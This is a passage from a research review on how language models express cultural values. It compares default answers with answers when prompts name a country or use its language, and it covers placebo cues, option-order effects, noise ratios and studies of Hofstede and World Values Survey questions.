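When the country was named, accuracy varied more between countries than between models. Averaged over the four models, the distance was 0.09 for Iran and 0.10 for Brazil, but 0.40 for Thailand, 0.35 for South Korea, 0.34 for Japan and 0.31 for Taiwan. Egypt was next at 0.30, but its distances ranged from 0.12 for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 0.48 for Qwen3.6-Plus.

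### Hofstede's questions and six countries

Results with another questionnaire are less encouraging. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave Hofstede's 24 questions to GPT-4, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large and two DeepSeek models. The prompt described an average person and either named no country or said the person was from China, France, India, Iran, Japan or the United States. Each model answered every question 50 times in each condition, at the setting that makes its answers vary most.

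The answers give scores on Hofstede's six dimensions. For individualism, the formula is

individualism = 35(m4 − m1) + 35(m9 − m6) + C

where m4 is the average answer to question 4, and so on, and C is a constant. A change of one point on a single five-point question therefore moves the score by 35 points. Luther and Brown added up the differences between a model's six scores and a country's to get one total distance.

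When no country was named, five of the eight models were closest to the United States, including both Chinese-made DeepSeek models. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 were closest to Iran. Mistral Large was far from all six countries.

Naming the six countries reduced the total distance from them for seven of the eight models. Summed over all models and countries, the distance fell by only 10 percent. It fell by 25 percent for Mistral Large, 24 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1, 14 percent for GPT-5 and 4 percent for GPT-4.1, but rose by 38 percent for Llama 3.1. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 had the widest range of scores across prompts, but five other models ended up closer to the six countries overall.

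The next table gives the average distance per model for each country.

| Country | No country named | Country named | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 128 | 112 | −13% |
| India | 159 | 124 | −22% |
| Iran | 141 | 146 | +4% |
| Japan | 209 | 169 | −19% |
| China | 210 | 173 | −17% |
| France | 164 | 186 | +14% |

Naming Japan or China in the prompt brought the models' answers closer to that country's scores, but a large gap remained. Naming Iran made little difference, and France became the worst fit of the six countries. When the prompt named France, all eight models gave answers closer to the American scores than to the French ones. On average, their answers for France were about as close to the American scores as their answers for the United States were.

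These distances are less reliable than they look because the researcher has to choose the constant C. For each dimension, Luther and Brown chose a C that puts the lowest and highest of their 56 scores equally far from 50. The constants therefore depend on which models and prompts the study included, and a different set would have changed every distance.

Comparing one model's scores for two countries avoids this problem because the constant cancels out. Seven of the eight models correctly scored the United States higher than China on individualism. The models did worse on masculinity, Hofstede's term for valuing competition and achievement over care and modesty. Japan has a very high masculinity score in the human data, but only DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4 rated it higher than the United States. Four models rated it lower, and two gave the two countries equal scores.

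Models do poorly on East Asian countries in all three lines of work: Taiwan on the original map; Thailand, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan on the newer one; and Japan and China with Hofstede's questions. But any one list is limited evidence. Iran was the most accurately placed of 40 countries on the cultural map, yet results for it got slightly worse when it was named in Hofstede's survey. The two studies used different models and different questions. The map's questions are largely about religion, politics and morality, while Hofstede's are largely about work.

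### Whether the movement is specific to the named country

These studies show that models have a default and that naming a country can move their answers away from it. A better fit does not show that the model responded to that particular country, because a real model, like the invented midpoint model, might move towards the middle whichever country the prompt names.

The published results rule out the extreme case, in which a model gives the central position for every country. On Daryani and colleagues' map, such a model would be 0.40 units away from the countries' actual positions on average. The four models came within 0.15 to 0.24 units, so their answers must have differed between countries in roughly the right way.

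A similar argument works for GPT-4o. Its default was 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan, so the two countries are at least 3.90 apart. Its answer for Jordan was within 0.36 of Jordan and its answer for Finland was within 2.43 of Finland, so the two answers were at least 1.1 apart. GPT-4o therefore distinguished Jordanians from Finns. We cannot tell from average distances whether it could also distinguish Jordanians from Libyans.

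Luther and Brown's full table of distances allows both kinds of off-target comparison. Across the 48 combinations of eight models and six countries, the model's answers were closer to the named country than to any of the other five in only 15 cases, while random matching would give about 8. Those 15 cases included four each for the United States, India and Iran, two for Japan, one for China and none for France.

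The results are no better when the prompts are compared with each other. In 12 of the 48 combinations of model and country, naming the target country gave a better fit to its people than naming any of the other five, and one more combination was a tie. For five of the eight models, naming France brought the answers closer to American scores than naming the United States did. These counts also depend on the choice of constants, but the drop in total distance for seven of the eight models is clearly compatible with little ability to tell the six countries apart.

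The design's other gap is that it tests only small changes in wording. Tao and colleagues averaged over ten wordings and saw no systematic effect of any one of them, which makes the models' map positions more reliable, but the wordings differed only by synonyms. On the same kind of map, Nguyen and Ahmad moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units by changing only the tone of the prompt, whereas naming a country improved GPT-4's fit by 1.0 on average. Mistral-7B was their most extreme case, and Qwen2.5-3B moved by only 0.1, so researchers need to compare the effects of wording and country separately for each model.

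## Tests with irrelevant cues, reworded questions and repeated sampling

If a model's answers change with every change in the prompt, they will also change when the prompt names a country. The answers for Egypt and the Netherlands may then differ for reasons unrelated to either country, just as the answers for house number 8 and house number 14 may differ. The surveys run with and without a named country cannot rule this out, because none of them tested the effect of adding an irrelevant detail.

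### A placebo trial

Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?*, borrowed the logic of a drug trial. Patients may improve simply because they have taken a pill, so researchers give some of them an inactive one and credit the drug only with the extra improvement. The study applied this logic to language models by comparing the effect of naming a country in the prompt with the effect of naming a favourite planet, which served as the placebo.

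The researchers used nine kinds of cue. Four pointed to a culture: country of residence, a personal name, a food and a word for a relative. The other five were a disease, a hobby, a favourite programming language, a favourite planet and a house number. Each kind had 30 versions, and each version had five wordings. Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 answered 50 questions from each of four datasets, for a total of 270,000 answers per model.

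Two of the datasets are culturally sensitive. In EtiCor, the model judges whether a behaviour is acceptable etiquette, and in CALI, it judges whether one statement follows from another in cases where Americans and Indians may disagree. The other two datasets, which were meant to be neutral, are science and economics questions from the exam collection MMLU and everyday moral judgments from ETHICS. If a model handled the cues sensibly, its answers would vary most when a cultural cue was paired with a culturally sensitive question, and little otherwise. To measure variation, the researchers counted how many of the five wordings produced each answer and calculated how much those counts varied across the 30 versions of a cue.

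Only GPT-4 came close to the expected pattern. The other three models' answers varied about as much with irrelevant cues as with cultural ones. Disease cues changed Llama 3's answers to the MMLU questions more than country cues did, and its answers on etiquette were unexpectedly sensitive to programming language cues.

Cultural cues for the same country also had different effects. Naming India changed 7 of Llama 3's 50 MMLU answers, while mentioning biryani changed 14. If a food affected the model through its association with a country, naming the food and naming the country should raise and lower accuracy together. Across the 30 countries, the correlations between different kinds of cultural cue ranged from 0 to 0.57, and most were below 0.15.

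Llama 3's written reasoning suggests how an irrelevant cue can change an answer. One ETHICS item describes a person who picks a neighbour's prize roses out of admiration. When the prompt mentioned someone learning the programming language Groovy, the model assessed the item's grammar and answered "acceptable". When the language was Java, it treated the item as a moral question and answered "non-acceptable".

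For these three models, the size of a change is no evidence of sensitivity to culture. The trial provides less evidence about direction, because it measured how much answers varied, not whether they moved towards the right ones. A model's answers could vary as much with planets as with countries and still move closer to Egyptians' answers when a prompt names Egypt. The neutral conditions were also imperfect. A disease may be relevant to some moral questions, and Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that a non-trivial share of the supposedly neutral questions were culturally sensitive. The ETHICS items on which GPT-4's answers varied most were dilemmas that cultures might resolve differently, so some of that variation may have been appropriate.

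### Personal details, jobs and new wordings

*Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (2023) had already found that the effect of describing a person's social background in a prompt depended strongly on the prompt's wording and the model family. Across seven models and seven datasets, these descriptions changed the models' answers and could improve them.

*Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* reports a placebo test of GPT-4o and a Claude model in which some irrelevant details moved the ratings more than personal ones did. This suggests that GPT-4's good results do not extend to every strong model. On five-point scales, personal details such as age and occupation moved GPT-4o's ratings by an average of 0.19 for offensiveness and 0.25 for politeness, and Claude's by 0.16 and 0.21. Only the personal details produced a pattern, with Claude's politeness shift growing from 0.16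 for the youngest people to 0.26 for those over 65. The researchers ran each experiment only once, so chance may explain part of the shifts from both kinds of detail.

A person's job is less clearly an irrelevant cue. In *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026) put the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map to five open-weight models, including Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-OSS 120B. Each prompt named one of 234 occupations instead of a country, as in "an average human being working as an accountant".

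The jobs changed the models' positions on the map. The average position of the five models shifted towards secular values for auditors, actuaries and cybersecurity analysts, often landing closest to the centre of the Confucian group of countries. It shifted towards traditional values for pastors and religious leaders, and towards the middle for police officers and judges. Most jobs still left it on the self-expression side, many of them near Protestant Europe, and hardly any brought it close to the African-Islamic or the West and South Asian group.

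A person's job can be relevant to their values, however. Pastors presumably attach more importance to God than auditors do, and the importance of God is one of the ten questions. The directions look sensible, although Eren and colleagues had no survey of real auditors and pastors to check them against. As the auditors show, a prompt that mentions only a profession can produce answers close to the East Asian average, so a position near a country on the map is weak evidence that a model has drawn on knowledge of that country.

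A personal detail that has a consistent effect under one wording of a prompt may have a different effect under another. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 personal attributes, such as tolerance of risk, in open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers estimated how much training had strengthened or weakened each attribute's effect on the model's answers under two wordings of the prompt. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.97 to 0.99, mainly because they had a similar average. Once the researchers subtracted that average, the correlations fell to between 0.15 and 0.63.

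Estimates from the old wording also predicted answers to new questions less well than fresh estimates did, in all six pairs of models tested this way. Changing the examples in the prompt or the country it mentioned often did less damage. A test of named countries that uses a single phrasing may therefore misjudge the differences between countries even when it measures the general strength of the response correctly.

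### The order and format of the options

Models can respond to how a survey question's answer options are presented instead of to their content. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models questions from a US Census Bureau survey. The answers depended heavily on the order and labels of the options. For example, models tended to choose whichever option was labelled A. When the researchers shuffled the options to cancel out these effects, the answers moved towards an even split, regardless of model size.

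A model that picks answers at random will split them evenly, so it will best match the groups whose own answers are most evenly spread. Its default answers can then appear to represent a particular population even though they don't depend on the questions.

More recent tests find a smaller problem in large models. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), reordering the options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" affected models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, while those with 70 billion or more were robust. *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) tested nine models on altered World Values Survey questions. Larger models were generally more robust, but all nine remained sensitive to paraphrase and to several changes at once.

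The remaining effect can be large compared with differences between societies. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the response scale for half of its samples, both with persona prompts and with OpinionGPT, a model with versions fine-tuned for different groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average answers differed by about 0.20 between the two orders, and later options were chosen more often. The paper's remedy is to ask half the time in each order and convert the answers back to one scale.

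*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) compared seven kinds of prompt change in models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Three of its datasets have correct answers, and three, including World Values Survey items, ask for opinions. The paper defines consistency as the share of a question's versions that received the model's most common answer.

| Change to the prompt | Consistency, questions with correct answers | Consistency, opinion questions |
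|---|---|---|
| Order of options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Labels of options | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |

Answers to opinion questions were less stable under every kind of change, but rewording reduced stability much less than reordering did. The figures for reordering may exaggerate the problem, because a consistency of 0.485 is surprisingly low for exam questions. A model that can answer a question correctly should do so wherever the correct option appears. Kamal and colleagues also identify the models only by family, so it is hard to tell whether the result applies to large models.

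Order effects weaken claims about defaults more than comparisons between countries. If a bias towards the last option is equally strong for every country named, it shifts all the answers in the same direction and leaves the differences between them intact. But a very strong bias will hide those differences, because the country's name then has little influence on the choice.

### Stability, extrapolation and steering

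Khan and colleagues made the broadest criticism of survey tests in 2025, based on experiments with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. To test stability, they took 180 questions from the collection that Durmus and colleagues had assembled. They reversed the order of the options and, separately, asked for an answer's text instead of its number. They compared the effects of these changes with the variation between people in 15 countries, which had a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing the format often shifted the models' answers by more than that, even in these large models.

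A second experiment looked for preferences in a practical task. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and the five models judged 600 pairs. The researchers changed how the models gave their ratings:

- Rating each letter separately, instead of comparing the two, significantly changed the preferences on three of Hofstede's six dimensions.
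- Asking for reasons before the rating changed them on three dimensions, most of all on long-term versus short-term orientation.
- Using a scale of four, five or six points changed them on five dimensions, though by small amounts.
- Telling the model to judge as a hiring manager, an applicant or a career coach changed them on three dimensions.

Khan and colleagues say these changes should not matter. That is fair for scale length, but less so for the role, since a career coach may reasonably value different things in a letter than an employer does. Giving reasons first is also a different task from giving a quick rating.

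To study extrapolation, they tested whether a few cultural dimensions are enough to predict how countries group on all six. The models answered Hofstede's questionnaire on behalf of 65 countries, and the researchers clustered the countries using all six dimensions and then fewer. With only one or two dimensions, the clusters matched the full set little better than chance. The same was true of the human survey data. This is a good reason not to generalise from a few questions, but the result reflects how loosely the cultural dimensions are related, not a fault specific to the models.

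To test steering, the researchers asked the models to answer as people from each of the 15 countries and measured the distance between the models' answers and people's. With a prompt from earlier research, this distance averaged 6.14 times the distance between people in different countries. A prompt optimised by software on half of the questions reduced the ratio to 1.94. On this measure, a Japanese person's answers would still be a better guide to Nigerian opinion than those of a model told to answer as a Nigerian.

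The comparison makes the models look worse than they are, because some of the distance comes from comparing a single choice with a national average. The ratio also doesn't show whether, for example, the models' answers for Nigeria were closer to Nigerians' own answers than the models' answers for Japan were. The drop from 6.14 to 1.94 is evidence that the first prompt led to an underestimate of what the models could do.

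Mazeika and colleagues claimed that GPT-4o values the lives of people from some countries more than others. In the last experiment, Khan and colleagues reproduced a ranking of 11 countries when the model had to prefer one side. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison and the ranking disappeared. A forced choice can create an apparent cultural preference. However, a model may have learned to choose the neutral answer whenever a question looks sensitive, so that answer is not necessarily more authentic. A forced choice may be the better guide to tasks in which the model has to pick someone.

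### Noise in a model's position on the map

Nguyen and Ahmad used their noise-to-signal ratio to test how precisely researchers can locate a model's default on the cultural map. The ratio compares the variation within a model, across repeated runs and reworded instructions, with the variation between models. They gave twelve models the ten questions that Tao and colleagues had used. The instructions had 30 versions, ten wordings in each of three tones (neutral, friendly and combative). The ten repeated runs differed only in their random seeds, the numbers that start a model's random choices.

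Three of the 120 combinations of model and question had no ratio because the model refused to answer. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of the other 117 and above 2 in 14. The median was 0.87 and the highest was 5.56. The table's last column gives each model's position between survival values (negative) and self-expression values (positive) in the neutral tone.

| Model | Median ratio | Questions with a ratio above 1 | Self-expression score |
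|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.00 | 2 of 10 | 6.05 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.00 | 0 of 10 | 1.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.25 | 2 of 10 | 3.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46 | 1 of 10 | 1.28 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.71 | 4 of 10 | 3.66 |
| AceGPT-7B | 0.93 | 4 of 9 | none |
| Phi3-Mini | 0.99 | 5 of 10 | 3.00 |
| Gemma2-2B | 1.10 | 5 of 10 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 1.14 | 6 of 10 | 3.66 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 1.34 | 4 of 8 | none |
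| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.54 | 7 of 10 | 2.72 |
| Yi-6B | 1.65 | 9 of 10 | 3.28 |

Model size alone does not explain these results, because GPT-4o was among the noisier models and the smaller GPT-4o-mini was among the most stable. The ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is probably too low, because the researchers could not vary its random seed and recorded no chance variation for it.

Tone shifted Mistral-7B's position by up to 2.4 units, which is comparable to the distance between some countries. The friendly and combative tones both tended to push models towards self-expression and secular values, so part of the variation is systematic. But even under the neutral tone, every model with a score leaned towards self-expression, including those from Chinese developers. The evidence for this general lean is therefore much stronger than the evidence that any model's default resembles one particular country.

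The ratio's signal is the difference between models. This matters for anchoring because the signal shrinks when all the models share a default. Suppose every model answered 8 or 9 on a ten-point question, depending on the wording. Their averages would be almost identical and the ratio would be high, even though every model clearly leaned towards the top of the scale. A ratio above 1 means that the question cannot reliably distinguish the models, but it does not mean that their shared lean is noise. Since no prompt named a country, the ratio also doesn't measure how the models respond to one.

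A low average ratio can also hide instability in individual models. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer from its first one under 25 of 29 other versions of the instructions. Many of the differences were modest, with a standard deviation of 1.23 on the ten-point scale. The question still looked fairly reliable across all the models because several answered 10 every time.

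Refusals cause a different kind of error. Llama3.1-8B declined the questions on homosexuality and abortion in all 30 versions. AceGPT-7B, a model adapted for Arabic speakers, declined the question on national pride and sometimes others, so neither model could be placed on the map. These topics are among those that best separate societies, so leaving out refusals removes some of the most informative questions. Counting a refusal as an unchanging answer would instead make the model look perfectly reliable.

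Rewording a question to avoid refusals can make the results worse. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT-7B sometimes declined the original question. With that wording, the median ratio for the question was 1.45, the highest of the ten. When they restored the survey's wording, "How important is God", the ratio fell to 0.95.

### Replies to the objection

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) found that the order of models on a cultural scale was more stable across sets of questions than it would be if defaults were mostly noise. The study gave 20 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 224 short dilemmas. Each dilemma had two legitimate courses of action, one more secular or more supportive of personal choice than the other. Most models saw each dilemma 30 times, at the setting that favours the most likely answer. The models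 repeated their answers 91.7 to 100 percent of the time, with a median near 99.5 percent.

Scores depended heavily on the situation. Across all models, the share of secular or pro-choice answers was 57 percent when the model acted on a user's behalf and 80 percent when it judged someone else's behaviour. The models' ranking was more consistent across roles and topics than would be expected by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role, though some models in the middle of the table moved nine places or more.

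This is a partial reply, since the study did not reword its dilemmas. It also kept the two options in a fixed order, and the secular or pro-choice option came second in 129 of the 141 dilemmas that the researchers could classify. A model that tended to choose the second option would therefore get a high and very stable score regardless of its values. A small pilot found no substantial order effect, but Didenko and colleagues no longer have a record of its size or which models it covered.

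When a prompt names a country, the direction of the change is the best evidence that the model isn't just reacting to extra text. Such a reaction would not be expected to move answers towards Jordan's when the prompt names Jordan and towards Iran's when it names Iran. In Daryani and colleagues' test of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and two other recent models, most of the average shift was towards the target country, which is hard to explain as a placebo effect. The placebo objection remains strong against results from small models, a single wording or a single question, and against any study that reports only how far the answers moved. It also fits Luther and Brown's results with Hofstede's questions, where naming the target country usually did not give the best match to its people.

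Repeated runs are not enough on their own, because they test whether a measurement gives the same result each time (reliability), not whether it measures what researchers think it measures (validity). A bathroom scale that always shows five kilos too many is reliable, and Qwen2.5-3B may be similar. Its answers hardly changed with tone or wording, yet its position on the secular axis was so extreme that it fell outside the researchers' chart.

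Questionnaires offer a simple check because they often include both a statement and its opposite, and people who agree with one tend to disagree with the other. Didenko and colleagues cite a study by Meyer and colleagues of 56 models and 29 questionnaires, in which scores on the two kinds of statement correlated at −0.69 to −0.82 in people but at +0.61 to +0.81 in models. Models that agreed with a statement were also inclined to agree with its opposite. On a questionnaire without reversed statements, this tendency would look like a consistent set of values.

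Stable answers to a questionnaire may not predict behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports correlations of at least 0.965 between repeated runs, but also a gap between what models report about themselves and how they behave.

A model can respond strongly to a persona and still be inaccurate. Zhou and colleagues compared human survey answers with answers from the same models before and after training. The trained version always responded more strongly to the description of a person, but its answers could match those of real people less closely. Adjusting the confidence of the models' answers removed most of this loss, but did not correct cases where a model had put the groups in the wrong order.

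## Experiments that vary language and named culture together

People seldom tell a model which country they come from, but most write in their own language, so language is a very common cultural cue, and often an unintended one. Durmus and colleagues (2023) found that naming a country brought a model's answers closer to those of people there, but translating the questions into a country's language did not. Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024), in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, found that the same model could express different values in Chinese and in English. These findings are compatible because an answer can change without becoming more accurate. Experiments that vary both the language and the named country can compare the two cues and show what happens when a prompt combines them.

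### Eleven languages and eleven countries

The broadest experiment of this kind is *LLMs and Cultural Values*, by Ayla Rigouts Terryn and Bram Bulté, which appeared as a preprint in November 2025 and in the journal Computational Linguistics in July 2026. The researchers put 63 questions to ten models from American, European and Chinese companies. Of these questions, 24 came from Hofstede's survey module and 39 from the World Values Survey. Each of 11 languages stood for one country, such as Hindi for India and Portuguese for Brazil, and first-language speakers checked the translations. Every question had four prompt variants:

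- the local language, with no stated perspective
- the local language, with a request to reply from the perspective of "a human"
- the local language, with a request to reply as a person of a given nationality
- English, with a request to reply as a person of a given nationality

Each prompt ran 12 times, which produced 332,640 answers.

The researchers left the prompt variant with no stated perspective out of their main analysis because the models switched between answering as a person and as a machine. With it, GPT-4 gave a usable answer only 55 percent of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 80 percent. A difference between two languages might then mean only that a model answered as a machine more often in one of them. The researchers instead used the prompts that asked for a human perspective as a substitute for the default.

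The design is not fully crossed, because the language and the nationality always match. For example, no prompt asks in Arabic for a Dutch view. The experiment can therefore compare the strength of the two cues but cannot show which one has more influence on the output when they conflict.

In their first analysis, the researchers calculated the pattern correlation for each question across the 11 countries. They left out questions on which countries hardly differ, such as the importance of family, and kept 23 from the World Values Survey along with Hofstede's six dimensions. The table gives the average correlation over all ten models.

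| Prompt | Hofstede dimensions | World Values Survey questions |
|---|---|---|
| Local language, "a human" | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Local language, named nationality | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| English, named nationality | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Naming a nationality improved the match much more than using the local language did. Translating a prompt that already named the nationality made the match worse, which the researchers had not expected. Some models depended on the named nationality more than others. On the World Values Survey questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro's correlation rose from 0.04 with the local language alone to 0.43 with a nationality named in English, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's rose from 0.27 to 0.42.

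Changing the prompt language alone moved the answers about as far as naming a nationality did, but mostly in a pattern unrelated to the survey results. On the World Values Survey questions, the standard deviation across countries averaged 16 percent of the mean answer with language alone and 18 percent with a nationality named in English, compared with 21 percent among people. On Hofstede's questions, the figures were 21 percent with language alone and 15 percent with a named nationality. This combination of high prompt sensitivity and little directional alignment is a milder form of the invented scrambled model's behaviour.

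The averages also don't show the strong compression on moral questions, where countries disagree most. For the justifiability of homosexuality, the figure was 59 percent among people, 10 percent for the models when only the prompt language varied, and 29 percent when English prompts named a nationality. The models' figures were lower because they rated homosexuality as highly justifiable under most prompts.

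The models did much better on some topics than others. When an English prompt named a nationality, the average correlation was 0.78 for Hofstede's individualism dimension and 0.37 for masculinity. Among the World Values Survey questions, the best matches were on the importance of religion and whether casual and premarital sex are justifiable. On the importance of politics, the correlation was negative under every prompt and lowest when an English prompt named the nationality, so naming it made the models' ordering of countries worse.

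One plausible reason English works better than the country's own language is that English prompts differ only in the nationality they name, while prompts in local languages also differ in the wording of the question, the answer scale and the instructions. Any effect of that wording on the model's answers adds noise. This explanation is incomplete because people also took the survey in translation, so the translated wording could have brought the model's answers closer to theirs.

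Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, found a similar loss. They gave Hofstede's questions to JEV, a model that returns a probability for each answer option and writes no text. The prompts described 12 Saudi and 12 matching American personas, or no persona, in English and Arabic. The difference between the Saudi and American personas pointed the same way as the difference between the two countries' Hofstede scores in all eight formulations of the request, but it was smaller in Arabic. When the persona description and the questions were in different languages, the reduction depended mainly on the language of the questions. This suggests that translating a question can weaken the effect of a stated nationality, although the study covers only one unusual model and one pair of countries.

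### Whose answers the prompts matched

In a second analysis, *LLMs and Cultural Values* correlates the models' answers across all 23 World Values Survey questions with the average answers in each country. These correlations partly reflect patterns that all societies share, so the differences between prompts and between countries matter more than the absolute size of the correlations.

The first column of figures below comes from English prompts that asked for a human perspective, the study's closest equivalent to an ordinary default. The last two columns come from English prompts that named a nationality, and they give the off-target comparisons between prompts and between countries.

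| Country | English, "a human" | Local language, "a human" | Local language, nationality | English, nationality | Against other prompts | Against other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.92 | +0.29 | +0.68 |
| United States | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.87 | +0.16 | +0.53 |
| Germany | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.85 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Japan | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.74 | +0.17 | +0.31 |
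| Egypt | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.48 | +0.31 | +0.01 |
| Russia | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.46 | +0.12 | +0.03 |
| China | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.43 | +0.17 | −0.02 |
| Iran | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| Brazil | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.40 | +0.02 | +0.07 |
| Turkey | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.32 | +0.14 | −0.14 |
| India | −0.03 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.20 | +0.10 | −0.23 |
| Average | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.55 | +0.16 | +0.16 |

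Both cues improved the average fit, but using the local language alone improved it about half as much as naming a nationality in English. In this analysis, naming a nationality worked slightly better in the local language than in English, so the advantage of English depends on the measure. Compared with the English default, naming a nationality in English moved the answers closer to all 11 countries, while using the local language alone moved them slightly further from Germany and Russia.

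On average, answers to prompts aimed at a country fitted its people better than answers to prompts aimed at other countries did, by 0.08 with language alone and by 0.16 with a named nationality in either language. Comparing how well the same answers fitted people in different countries necessarily gives the same averages, but these come almost entirely from the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. For the other seven countries, the answers fitted the target country's people about as well as people elsewhere, or worse.

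The prompts failed most clearly for India. When English prompts asked for an Indian person's view, the answers correlated at 0.72 with those of Americans, 0.67 with those of Germans and only 0.20 with those of Indians. Of the 11 populations, only the Chinese matched these answers less closely. Prompts that asked for an Arab person's view produced answers that correlated at 0.57 with those of Indians. Hindi prompts that named no nationality also matched Indian respondents slightly better than English prompts that asked for an Indian's view.

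The Arab perspective is a partial exception to the anchoring. It moved the answers further from the default than any other cue, cutting the correlation with Dutch respondents from 0.81 to 0.17 and raising the correlation with Egyptians from 0.09 to 0.48. But the answers correlated more strongly with those of Iranians (0.67) and Turks (0.62), and they matched each of these groups better than the answers to prompts that named the group. The models may have given a generally more religious or traditional profile instead of a specifically Egyptian one. The Egyptian comparison is also weaker than the others because the prompts asked for an Arab person while the survey answers came from Egypt, and because the Egyptian survey left out four of the 23 questions, on homosexuality, prostitution, premarital sex and casual sex.

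Japan is among the best-matched countries here, despite the poor results for Japan on the cultural map and with Hofstede's questions. On these 23 questions, average answers in Japan correlate strongly with those in Germany, the Netherlands and the United States, so a default that fits those three countries will also fit Japan. English prompts that asked for a German's view matched Japanese respondents at 0.72, almost the same as prompts that asked for a Japanese person's view. Japan's high score is therefore weak evidence that the models know how Japanese values differ from German ones.

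### Chinese-made models and the Chinese language

In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen best fitted respondents from the same four countries as the other models, rather than Chinese respondents, which suggests that a model's default doesn't reflect its developer's country. The large share of English in training data probably explains only part of the pattern. Llama 3.1's developer tuned it for German, English, Hindi and Portuguese but not for Dutch or Japanese, yet it matched the Netherlands and Japan much better than India and Brazil.

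Luther and Brown (2025) tested prompts whose language and named country conflicted, as well as prompts where they matched, in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) They gave Hofstede's 24 questions to DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, in English and in Chinese. In each language, the prompt named the United States, China or no country, and each model completed the survey 20 times under each of these six conditions. The table gives the average distance per model, calculated as in Luther and Brown's study of six countries.

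| Prompt | Distance from the United States | Distance from China |
|---|---|---|
| English, no country | 109.1 | 225.0 |
| Chinese, no country | 144.6 | 190.9 |
| English, that country named | 113.7 | 158.0 |
| Chinese, that country named | 142.5 | 176.5 |

Compared with the English default, asking in Chinese reduced the distance from China by 15 percent, naming China in English reduced it by 30 percent, and doing both reduced it by 22 percent. The correlations across countries in *LLMs and Cultural Values* follow the same order. Results from the conflicting prompts suggest that doing both had less effect than naming China in English because naming either country made only a small difference in Chinese, while naming China made a large difference in English.

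Both DeepSeek models stayed closer to the United States than to China in all six conditions, even when a Chinese prompt told them to answer as someone from China. When the prompt was in English and named no country, DeepSeek-V3 had the smallest distance from the United States of the six models, at 68.5. Some OpenAI models adapted to China more easily. GPT-4.1 came within 89 points of China when the prompt was in Chinese, the closest match to China in the study. By default, GPT-4 was nearer to China (128) than to the United States (192), but naming the United States reversed the order.

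The exact distances are unreliable because Luther and Brown again had to choose the constants in Hofstede's formulas. The comparison included only two countries, so "closer to the United States" does not mean that a model resembles Americans more than, say, Australians. Still, the result for DeepSeek agrees with the wider comparison of 11 countries, which used a different measure.

A much-cited study found more influence from the Chinese language. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, a paper in Nature Human Behaviour, gave GPT and ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, psychological tests in English and Chinese. Jackson Lu, who led the work, is a professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management. The study measured two things that psychologists have found to differ between Americans and Chinese people:

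- Social orientation is independent if someone puts personal goals first and interdependent if group goals come first.
- Cognitive style is analytic if someone relies on formal logic and explains behaviour by personality, and holistic if they pay more attention to context.

MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds* describes a study that tested two models in Chinese and English. The models rated statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group" and chose among pairs of circles whose degree of overlap represented closeness to family or colleagues. They also judged whether personality or circumstances had caused someone's behaviour, solved logic puzzles and estimated the chance of future change. The researchers collected 100 answers per measure in each language. Both models gave more interdependent and more holistic answers in Chinese than in English.

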